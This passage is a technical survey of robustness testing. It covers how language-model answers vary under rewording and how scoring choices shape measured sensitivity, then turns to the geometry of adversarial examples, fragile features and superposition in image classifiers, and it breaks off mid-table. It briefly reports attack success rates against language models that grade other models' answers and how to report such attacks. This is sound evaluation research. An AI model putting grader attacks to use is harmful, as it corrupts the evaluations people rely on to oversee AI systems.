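An overall pass rate of 99.8% is reassuring for an average but less so for an adversarial test, because a search for rewordings that cause errors tends to collect the few that changed the question. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which trains a model to write paraphrases that cause factual errors, therefore counts a failure only if a check finds the paraphrase equivalent to the original question.

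### Comparing answers by meaning

Exact text comparison exaggerates instability. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that the wording of repeated outputs differed 1% to 7% of the time, but their meaning matched in more than 99% of cases when a language model compared them. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) measures agreement of the full text and of the final answer separately over ten runs. Final-answer agreement is easy to calculate for multiple-choice questions and sums, where a program can extract the answer.

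For longer answers, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) propose a statistical test in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. The tester collects the same number of answers to the original prompt and the changed prompt, and a separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The tester then compares the similarity scores between pairs of original answers with the scores between original and new answers. If changing the prompt has no effect, the two sets of scores should look alike.

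To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, the tester shuffles all the answers into two new groups, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times. If 9 of 999 shuffles give a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (1 + 9)/(1 + 999), or 0.01. A tester who tries ten variants should require a p-value below 0.005 for each instead of 0.05, because ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm.

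The result depends on how well the similarity score captures meaning. "You may turn right on red" and "You may not turn right on red" can get a high score because they share nearly all their words. The tester should try the score on such pairs first, and have people read a sample of the answers.

### Results on recent models

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, tested three models on 150 tasks that require a correctly written call to a software function. They ran each unchanged prompt ten times at temperature 0, and each of four variants five times. The variants only removed extra spaces, put labels around the request, or added a general instruction before or after it. The statistics that Chen and colleagues report imply the following rates, where two runs disagree if one is right and the other wrong:

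| Model | Accuracy with the four variants | Disagreement between unchanged runs | Disagreement between two variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71–73% | about 0.1% | 0.9–3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | about 1.0% | 0.3–1.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80–82% | about 1.2% | 2.7–4.4% |

Accuracy hardly changed because new errors and corrections nearly cancelled out. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the wording had little more effect than running the same prompt again. The difference between the two effects was clearer for the other two models, but it was at most about 3.4 points.

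Open-ended questions get much less stable answers. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, asked GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recommend products with the help of web search. They measured the overlap between two answers as the number of brands in both divided by the number of distinct brands in either. The overlap was 0.50 to 0.61 between runs of the same prompt and 0.288 between rewordings such as "best CRM" and "top CRM" (software for managing customer relations). The same-prompt runs used a different set of prompts from the rewordings, so the gap is approximate.

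The overlap fell to 0.135 when the new wording added a requirement, such as a country or a type of company. This drop does not indicate instability, because a buyer in Germany may need different software from a buyer in Britain.

Repeated runs matter even more if the score counts ideas. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that repeated sampling explained 34% of the variance in the number of ideas, while the choice of prompt explained only 4%. For originality, sampling explained 11% and the prompt 36%. A tester who collects only one answer per prompt could easily mistake random variation in the number of ideas for an effect of the prompt.

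Romanou and colleagues tested a wider range of changes on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level changes, such as typing errors | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
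| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.9 |

These figures are higher than the average effect of each kind of change because they include only the most harmful variant in each group. The typing errors were also frequent, since each word had a 50% chance of an error by default. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they describe their estimate of the variation due to wording as an upper bound. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may perform differently.

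Small losses can still change how models rank. One change to the prompts reordered six open-weight models in 63% of cases. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) repeated its tests three times and found that the variation between runs was small compared with the accuracy lost when people reworded the questions.

### Sensitivity caused by the scoring method

Sclar and colleagues found that changing a prompt's format could alter the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how testers score the answers. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and the answer format.

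In a common scoring method, the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options instead of reading its answer. With this method, the accuracy of Gemma 2 on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. For the four open-weight models, the same change raised the average correlation between model rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

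A program can sometimes replace a language model as the judge. On mathematics problems, one that recognized equivalent expressions gave equally stable rankings.

However, Hua and colleagues' results do not show that individual answers are stable. People checked answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets, and 73% of the questions were answered correctly under all 12 templates or incorrectly under all 12. The share was 52% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how many of these changes came from the templates.

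*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) separates wrong answers from answers that the scoring program cannot read. Using 140,000 outputs from four models, it reports the ranges of both accuracy and the share of readable answers across prompt formats. The distinction also matters for Chen and colleagues' function calls, where malformed output caused 30% of failures for Llama 3.1 8B and less than 1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A malformed answer is a failure if another program has to read it, but the tester should not mark a correct answer wrong for its format if a person will read it.

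### The October 2026 study of input variations

Maloyan's PhD thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026), includes a small experiment with GPT-4o mini. Maloyan wrote 20 prompts and made five variants of each by inserting words, reordering words or changing punctuation, with an edit distance of 1 or 2. The model answered each of the 120 prompts once at temperature 0.

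The first measure compares output distributions, which are the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. At each position in the answer, Maloyan calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions for the original and the changed prompt. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and ln 2 if they have no token in common.

distribution score = 1 − largest value, over the five variants, of the average divergence / ln 2

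The average score was 0.115, where 1 means no difference. Scores for individual prompts ranged from 0.005 to 0.540. The second measure, the share of variants for which the full answer text stayed exactly the same, was 0.050, or 5 of 100.

These scores probably understate the model's stability. An exact comparison penalizes a moved comma as much as a reversed conclusion. The distribution score has a similar weakness because it compares answers position by position. "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing, but no word is in the same position in both. Once two answers diverge, the score compares probabilities for unrelated parts of the sentence.

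The experiment also has no baseline for how often answers change when the prompt stays the same. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated identical prompts on the same model and notes that outputs can vary even at a fixed temperature, so some of Maloyan's 95 changed answers might have changed even with identical input. However, Maloyan could see only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which probably made the distributions look more alike than they were.

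The thesis concludes that the results are consistent with distribution scores being at least as high as exact-match scores, but that a larger sample is needed to confirm this. However, the two scores measure different things, because the distribution score takes the worst of five variants and the exact-match score averages over all of them. Neither measures how often a small change made an answer wrong.

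### Reporting an adversarial result

Adversarial tests on text usually report an attack success rate, the share of prompts for which the search found a successful change. Like any adversarial result, this rate holds only for the threat model used. In another of Maloyan's experiments, on language models that grade other models' answers, the success rate against GPT-4 was 32.4% for a simple attack and 45.7% for an adaptive one. Each figure comes from 200 trials and has a margin of error of about 7 points.

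The report should state the threat model, including the adaptive attack's limit of 1,000 model calls, and define a successful attack. Maloyan counted an attack as successful if a grade moved by at least two points or the preferred answer changed. If regrading the unchanged text sometimes produces the same changes, the tester should also report how often this happens.

### Unfamiliar text when the training data are secret

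An OOD test needs a reference distribution, but many developers of language models do not disclose their training data, so testers cannot use methods that measure distance from those data. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, scores an input as unusual if its features lie far from those of training examples with the same predicted label. A tester with neither the examples nor access to the model's features cannot calculate that score. The tester can instead measure distance from a public collection of web pages, but this shows only whether a text is unusual for that collection.

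Questions written after a model's training ended offer partial evidence. If training ended in June 2025, the training data cannot include a question written in December 2026. The tester has to confirm that the provider has not updated the model since June 2025, and turn off web search. Even then, a new exam question may closely resemble hundreds of old ones, so a correct answer does not show that the model can handle an unfamiliar kind of problem. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) tests models on theory-of-computation tasks that it calls unseen, but the theory is standard textbook material.

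A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have failed to apply what it learned to a new case or may only lack a fact, such as who won a recent election. A better test is to supply the new facts in the prompt and ask the model to reason about them.

New questions may also simply be harder. A second model whose training ended before either set appeared can help to estimate this. In the invented figures below, the old questions date from 2024 and the new ones from December 2026:

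| Model | Training ended | Old questions | New questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2025 | 88% | 79% | 9 points |
| B | 2023 | 70% | 65% | 5 points |

Model B cannot have seen either set, so its drop suggests that the new questions are harder. If the extra difficulty affects both models equally, about 4 points of model A's drop remain, which familiarity with the old questions could explain. The comparison works only once for each set, because later models may train on the new questions after publication.

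Rewriting public questions takes less work but gives weaker evidence. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that paraphrasing science questions lowered the accuracy of two small models. The models may have memorized the original wording, or they may be sensitive to wording in general. Paraphrasing newly written questions by the same method would help to separate these explanations, because a model cannot have memorized new questions.

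Dialects raise a similar problem, since the web contains some writing in many of them. A tester can have native speakers write each question in both the dialect and the standard language, check that the meanings match, and measure the excess disagreement and the loss of accuracy as for any other rewording. This shows whether the model works less well for speakers of the dialect, but not that the dialect was absent from training. The tester should therefore call the result a dialect gap unless the developer can confirm what the training data contained.

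## Why the same model scores differently on the four tests

How far an input can move before a model's prediction changes depends on the direction of the move. The prediction changes at the decision boundary. An adversarial change moves the input to this boundary by the shortest path, while random noise moves it almost parallel to the boundary. For a linear classifier, simple formulas give how much farther random noise must move the input to change the prediction.

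### A chosen change and Gaussian noise

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the d numbers in a photograph by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. A positive score, w·x + b, means "stop" and a negative one means "give way". The boundary is flat, and the margin of a photograph is:

m = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

An attacker who knows the weights can move the photograph straight towards the boundary and reach it with a change of L2 length m. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every number spreads over all d directions, but only its component along the shortest path matters. That component is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however large d is, so:

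probability that the label changes = Φ(−m/σ)

Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below z. The noise components in the other d − 1 directions don't move the photograph closer to the boundary, but they make the noise vector much longer, about σ√d.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If m is the length of the smallest adversarial change that changes the label, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number, then noise changes the label on 1% of draws when m/σ is 2.33, which makes σ about 0.43m. The total length of the noise is about σ × √150,528, or 388σ, so the noise is about 0.43 × 388 = 167 times as long as the adversarial change.

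| Input | Numbers | Noise length for 1% changed labels | Noise length for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels | 2 | 0.6m | 1.1m |
| 32 × 32 colour image | 3,072 | 24m | 43m |
| 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | 167m | 303m |

Scores on the tests hardly differ when an input has only two pixels, but when it has many, a network can average 97.64% stability under noise and still have 0% robust accuracy, as one did in PRBench.

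### A limit on every pixel

The gap is just as large under an L∞ budget ε. Suppose all the weights have the same size a, with either sign. The worst change moves each of the d input values by ε in the harmful direction and shifts the score by aεd. Uniform noise within the same limit has a standard deviation of ε/√3 per value, but its effects partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the score is only aε√(d/3).

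worst shift / standard deviation under noise = d / √(d/3) = √(3d)

For d = 3,072, an attack that uses its whole budget can move the input exactly 96 standard deviations of the random noise toward the decision boundary. If an attack needs only a thirtieth of the budget to change the label, the boundary is 3.2 standard deviations away, and random noise that uses the whole budget changes the label on about 0.07% of draws.

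For unequal weights, the ratio is √3 × ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. It is 2.4 for the earlier two-pixel classifier with weights of 3 and −4, and 1.7 for a model that reads a single pixel. The gap is therefore largest for models that add up many small contributions.

### Where a systematic shift falls

A constant offset moves every input by the same amount in the same direction. If that direction makes an angle θ with the shortest path to the boundary, only the fraction cos θ of the shift brings the input closer. The prediction changes at length:

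m / cos θ

| Angle θ | Length needed |
|---|---|
| 0° | m |
| 60° | 2m |
| 80° | 5.8m |
| 89° | 57m |
| 90° | no length is enough |

A typical random direction in 150,528 dimensions is at about 89.85° to the shortest path that changes the prediction, so the input must move about 388 times as far in that direction to change it. The effect of a systematic shift depends on the model's weights and can range from none to that of an adversarial change. A brightness offset is the most damaging change possible for its size if all the weights are equal and positive, but it has no effect if the weights are equal in size and half are negative.

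The errors are also one-sided, as they were for the miscalibrated thermometer. If a shift of length s raises the "stop" score, it changes the label of every "give way" photograph with a margin below s × cos θ, but it doesn't change the label of any "stop" photograph. An attacker can choose the harmful direction separately for each photograph, and so cause errors in both classes.

In a neural network, the shortest path differs between inputs, so the same shift makes a different angle with each path. But according to *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026), the existence of universal perturbations suggests that these paths lie in a small shared set of directions. This would explain how a single pattern could change 85% of CaffeNet's labels.

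### Curved boundaries

The boundaries of neural networks are curved, so the linear formulas may not apply to them. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much curvature the formulas can tolerate. They first considered an attacker who can use only combinations of k randomly drawn directions but can choose the worst combination. With k = 1 the change is random, and with k = d it is fully adversarial. For a linear classifier, they proved that with high probability:

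length needed ≈ m × √(d/k)

An attacker who can change an input in only k of its d dimensions does best to move in the available direction closest to the shortest path to the decision boundary. The cosine of the angle between the two is typically about √(k/d), so by the rule for systematic shifts, the change must be about √(d/k) times as long as the margin m. For a single random direction, the required length is of the order of m√d but varies widely between draws. An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times as long as the margin, which may still be too faint to see. Noise that is almost entirely random can therefore still do damage if somebody controls a small part of it.

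To extend the result to curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature with balls. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that touches the point and fits entirely on one side, and do the same on the other side. The smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary is q, and the curvature is κ = 1/q. A flat boundary has a curvature of 0, and a sphere of radius R has a curvature of 1/R. The √(d/k) rule still holds, up to a constant factor, if:

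κ × m ≤ (0.2/ζ) × (k/d)

The factor ζ is close to 1 when k is in the hundreds or more. When k is 1% of d, the condition requires the smallest ball to have a radius at least about 500 times the margin. For one random direction in a 224 by 224 image, the radius must be more than 750,000 times the margin. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a more curved boundary may also follow the rule.

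The experiments used 1,000 random images for each of four image classifiers, including VGG-19 on ImageNet. For k between a quarter and a hundredth of d, the average measured length was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted one. κ is difficult to estimate in so many dimensions, so the researchers drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries instead. The boundaries looked nearly flat except where those of different classes met. Those junctions do not violate the condition, because it applies to each pair of classes separately. The measurements support the rule for restricted attacks on networks of that period, but they are weaker evidence for a single random direction, where the condition is much stricter.

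### From an error rate in noise to a nearby error

The linear formula also works in reverse. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used it to predict the distance from a clean image to its nearest error. If a linear model misclassifies a share μ of noisy copies of the image, then:

distance to the nearest error = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

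This is the same expression as the certified radius in randomized smoothing, with p = 1 − μ. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. For a 32 by 32 colour image, the noise has a length of about 5.54. A model that is right on 99% of the noisy copies therefore still has an error about 24 times closer to the original image than those copies are.

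Ford and colleagues tested the linear prediction on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise scale that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction. They concluded that adversarial examples are about as close to the images as one would expect from the error rates in noise, so explaining them doesn't require a strangely shaped decision boundary.

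The prediction can be far off for individual images. For a photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws, which implies an error at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found an error at 0.189, but an attack that accepted any wrong label found one at 0.024.

### Where the half-space assumption fails

The formula assumes that the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose instead that the errors fill all the space more than 5.71 from the clean image. Noise with σ = 0.1 would still produce errors on about 1% of draws, because its length varies slightly around 5.54. But the nearest error would be about 25 times as far away as the formula predicts.

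A model can also score well under random noise but poorly under attack. If the inputs it misclassifies form a thin spike that reaches almost to the clean image, random noise will very rarely land in the spike, but an attack can find it.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits the median distance from a noisy copy of an image to its nearest error to at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the error region. In the example with all errors beyond 5.71, this limit is 0.23, and a typical noisy copy is about 0.17 from an error. The theorem does not limit the distance from the clean image to its nearest error.

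Ford and colleagues found two exceptions to the half-space picture. One was an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose errors were further away than its performance in noise implied. The other was an adversarially trained network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. This network appears to turn each pixel black or white at a threshold, which removes small changes but not large ones. It resisted small L∞ changes, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

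Training against one kind of change can also leave a model more sensitive to another. The table shows the accuracy of Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks under the most severe contrast loss and fog:

| Training | Contrast loss | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7% | 76.6% |
| Adversarial | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| With Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 19.4% | 38.0% |

One possible reason is that both methods teach a network to ignore faint patterns, and in a low-contrast picture every pattern is faint.

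Light JPEG compression, a small change that follows a consistent rule, did far more harm than its size would suggest. An ImageNet network trained with noise was 57% accurate under the strongest Gaussian noise when the researchers added the noise in memory. It was 10% accurate on the published files, which had the same corruption but were saved as JPEGs, although people can hardly see the difference.

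### Why unfamiliar inputs need a further explanation

The margin describes only the region around one input, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input may lie far outside that region. Two random points in the space of 32 by 32 colour images are about 22.6 apart, roughly a hundred times the distance of 0.23 in the example above. Photographs are closer together than random points, but the margins for photographs of domestic signs are still little help in predicting how the model will label a foreign sign.

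A model's confidence is also unreliable far from the training data. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli started from images of pure noise and adjusted them until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. Many of the resulting images still looked like noise to people.

Small changes to a photograph also leave spurious correlations intact, such as the one between "speed limit 50" signs and houses. Suppose a model scores photographs for "speed limit 50" using two cues, each worth +1 if present and −1 if absent:

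score = 2 × (digits "50") + 3 × (houses nearby)

In the domestic photographs, nearly all "50" signs stand near houses and score 2 + 3 = 5. A "50" sign on a country road scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the model gets it wrong. Noise and small adversarial changes cannot add or remove a house, so this model could pass both of those tests on domestic photographs and still fail on the new photographs. A larger margin would not help, because the model has learned the wrong rule.

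### Predictive but fragile features

The formulas explain why the tests give different scores, but not why models' boundaries are so close to their inputs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute this to patterns that predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst permitted δ for each input. A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust, or fragile.

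A hypothetical classifier illustrates how such a feature leads to four different scores. Suppose each of 3,072 readings averages +0.05 for one class and −0.05 for the other, with independent Gaussian variation of standard deviation 1. A single reading predicts the class correctly only 52% of the time, but the sign of the sum of all the readings does so 99.7% of the time.

| Test | Change | Accuracy |
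|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 99.7% |
| Random | uniform noise between −0.1 and +0.1 on each reading | 99.7% |
| Systematic | +0.1 on every reading | about 50% |
| Adversarial | up to 0.1 on each reading, in the worst direction | 0.3% |
| OOD | new data in which the readings are unrelated to the class | 50% |

The random, systematic and adversarial changes all stay within the same L∞ budget. Random noise cancels out in the sum, the systematic offset pushes both classes towards the same answer, and the attack pushes each class towards the wrong answer. The OOD inputs no longer contain the pattern, so the model fails on them for a different reason.

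To show that real datasets contain fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues adversarially altered each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network gave it a different label, then stored the altered image under that label. A picture of a dog with an invisible change might be labelled "cat", so the whole training set looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

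| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% |
| Relabelled with a random class | 63.3% |
| Relabelled by a fixed rule for each class | 43.7% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because it makes the visible content of the training pictures consistently point to the wrong class. A network that learned from that content would score below the 10% expected from guessing, so the invisible changes must have carried useful information.

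This view also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both can learn the same fragile patterns from similar data. Among five network designs, those that learned more from the relabelled images were also more easily fooled by examples made for the original network. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that researchers who had doubted the results replicated and extended them. But Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite some built not to use these patterns.

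### The geometric explanation

A rival view is that nearby errors come from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, regardless of which features a model learns. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) points out that a network's decision boundary appears far from the data in most random slices through the input space, but is very close in a few chosen directions.

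Some versions of this view rest on theorems about concentration of measure, the tendency of points in many dimensions to lie close to any large region. One theorem covers images with d values between 0 and 1. It gives a lower limit on the probability that an image is either misclassified or has an adversarial example with a mean squared change of at most γ:

1 − U × exp(−πdγ) / (2π√(dγ))

U is the highest probability density of the image's class. If U stays fixed while d grows, the limit given by the formula approaches 1 and no classifier can be robust. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, tested whether U stays fixed, using photographs of seeds and food and AI-generated pictures. They estimated that each class occupies a tiny part of the space, and that this part shrinks at least exponentially as d grows. U then grows so fast that the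 limit falls below zero, so the formula can't be used to show whether a classifier of real images can be robust.

Yet attacks got easier at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four sizes. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images. From 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, that change fell by a factor of about 6 for the food pictures and more than 20 for the generated pictures.

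Whether the changes grew or shrank depends on the measure. By the paper's figures, their L2 length grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, because the larger pictures have 39 times as many numbers. But the L2 length of a picture grows by a factor of about 6, so the changes became smaller relative to the picture. The paper does not establish whether the cause is the geometry, the data or the networks.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a different geometric account, based on the region of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They estimated that, for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, images in this region vary substantially in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. If each region extends in nearly every direction, any image is likely to be near the region of some other class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher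 robust accuracy, as this account predicts.

This evidence has two weaknesses. The samples began as random noise, which already varies in every direction, so the method probably favours high estimates. Also, in the simplified mathematical model that Salvatore and colleagues use, the typical distance between a random image and a full-dimensional region is about 7, far more than the 0.23 in the earlier example, so the model supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

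*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) provides more direct evidence from an artificial visual task whose true boundary was known. When the study allowed only changes that produced another realistic image, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Most attacks on that task therefore worked by producing images outside the set that the model had learned to classify.

### Features that share the same directions

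The two explanations are compatible, and superposition may connect them. Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that an attacker can activate many overlapping features slightly, and the small effects add up to a large error in one of them. Small effects add up in the same way in the classifier with 3,072 readings.

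In small artificial networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly in ResNet18, a real network. Robust versions had less superposition by that measure, but the researchers could not change superposition directly to test whether that affected robustness. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

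In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) repeated the small-network experiment with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, while ordinary training dropped none at two of the four settings. This fits the idea that adversarial training removes fragile features, but the experiment made the weak features easy to drop. The strong features were 30 times as large, so dropping the weak ones added very little to the network's error.

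### Fragile features in medical images

A feature that fails under attack may still work under other changes. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested this on five sets of small medical images in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*. They first repeated the relabelling experiment with random classes. Networks trained only on fragile features reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.6% on pneumonia X-rays, compared with 50% for guessing.

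They then compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. The figures are balanced accuracies, which give every class equal weight:

| Images and training | Clean | Corrupted | AutoAttack, L∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% | 0% |
| Tissue slides, adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% | 0% |
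| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% | 59.0% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy but raised accuracy on corrupted images for every set except the pneumonia X-rays. Mouton and colleagues conclude that fragile features improve accuracy on familiar images but reduce it on changed ones. On tissue slides, the adversarially trained network did worse on corrupted images than under attack, which can happen because the corruptions, unlike the attack, are not limited to 4/255.

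The corrupted images that Mouton and colleagues call out-of-distribution are the original test images with added noise, blur, compression or contrast changes. Results on these images show how the networks handle a mixture of random and systematic changes, but not how the networks would handle scans from another hospital. The benefit of adversarial training may also depend on which corruptions the test includes, since it made Ford and colleagues' network much worse under fog and low contrast.

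## Whether passing one test predicts passing another

A tester with time for only one or two of the four tests needs to know how well their results predict the others. The definitions guarantee only that a model which withstands every change within a budget also withstands noise and offsets within it. A model that withstands noise and offsets may still fail on other changes within the budget, and the guarantee doesn't cover thick fog or a foreign road sign.

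Where the guarantee doesn't apply, the evidence comes from experiments. Some researchers train a model to resist one kind of change and measure how well it performs under another. Others check whether the models or images that do badly on one test also do badly on a second.

### Training against noise and against attacks

PRBench, a benchmark of noise robustness, tests the same models with both random noise and attacks. Zhang and colleagues produced 229 models using 13 training methods, ten network designs and seven image datasets. The table shows three versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For the second, the researchers added uniform noise to the training images, and for the third, they used projected gradient descent (PGD) to find a damaging change to each training image. Both methods limited the change to 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

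| Training | Clean accuracy | Stability under uniform noise, radius 0.03 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | about 0% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The noise can change each pixel value by at most a set radius. Training on noise reduced the failure rate under noise from 2.36% to 0.88% but gave the model almost no resistance to attacks. Training on PGD attacks instead reduced the failure rate under noise to 0.37%. This asymmetry fits the geometry of high-dimensional inputs, in which random noise rarely moves an input along the short path to an error that an attack finds.

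PGD training even gave greater stability under Gaussian noise than training on Gaussian noise did. At a nominal noise strength of 0.12, four times the training limit, stability was 30.6% after ordinary training, 70.5% after training on Gaussian noise and 91.5% after PGD training.

One noise-based training method makes 20 random draws for each training image and concentrates on those with the highest loss. The resulting model was 33.45% accurate under a 20-step PGD attack but 0% accurate under C&W, a stronger gradient attack. A tester who ran only the PGD attack would have wrongly concluded that training on noise can protect against attacks.

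### Counting the same images in both scores

The noise score's denominator includes only images that the model classified correctly without noise, whereas the attack score's includes all test images. Zhang and colleagues leave misclassified images out of the noise score because keeping a wrong answer is not a useful kind of robustness. But this also hides the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training causes, a loss that Bunzel's *VanillaBench* found in many other models.

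Multiplying stability by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that a model classifies correctly both with and without noise, averaged over the noise draws. For ordinary training at radius 0.03, this share is 0.9485 × 0.9764, or 92.6%.

| Training | Radius 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
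| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |

By this measure, PGD training gives the worst result under the weakest noise and the best under the strongest. If a camera's noise never exceeds 0.03, or about 8 brightness units, PGD training does about 9 percentage points worse than ordinary training. It overtakes noise training only at a noise level between 0.08 and 0.10.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that separate methods of training against noise may be largely unnecessary in practice, because adversarial training already makes predictions so stable. The table supports this only for strong noise, or for users who care more about whether answers are stable than about how many are correct.

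### Larger networks and larger images

Five vision transformers, a newer type of network, show the same one-way pattern on CIFAR-10. All five had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack after ordinary or noise training, and 38% to 43% after PGD training.

However, adversarial training was less useful against noise for the transformers. At radius 0.12, the strongest noise, the largest transformer, ViT-L, kept 88.1% of its correct predictions after ordinary training, 90.9% after noise training and 97.5% after PGD training. As shares of all images, these figures are 86.7%, 89.1% and 85.6%, so PGD training gave the worst result. By the second measure, noise training was better than PGD training at that radius for four of the five transformers. The transformers had already been trained before the experiment, which may be why the ordinary versions tolerated noise fairly well.

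Zhang and colleagues report that models trained with noise had almost no resistance to strong attacks on any of seven datasets, one of which contains 224-by-224-pixel photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. Noise training can therefore fail to protect against attacks on larger images as well as small ones. The benchmark doesn't cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and it provides little evidence about models trained on huge collections of web images.

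### Ranking models that already resist attacks

A model with some resistance to attacks is usually highly stable under noise, but higher accuracy under attack does not imply greater stability under noise. PRBench includes seven ResNet-18 models trained on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10. The model with the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack (44.0%) had the highest stability under noise of radius 0.12 (95.5%), while the model with the highest accuracy (49.1%) had a stability of 94.5%. These differences are small, but they give no reason to choose a model for noisy conditions by its accuracy under attack.

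The *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* paper reports a larger trade-off. Zhang and colleagues changed adversarial training to give less weight to the examples with the highest loss, so that a few extreme cases would not dominate. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Stability, noise scale 0.1 | Stability, noise scale 0.2 |
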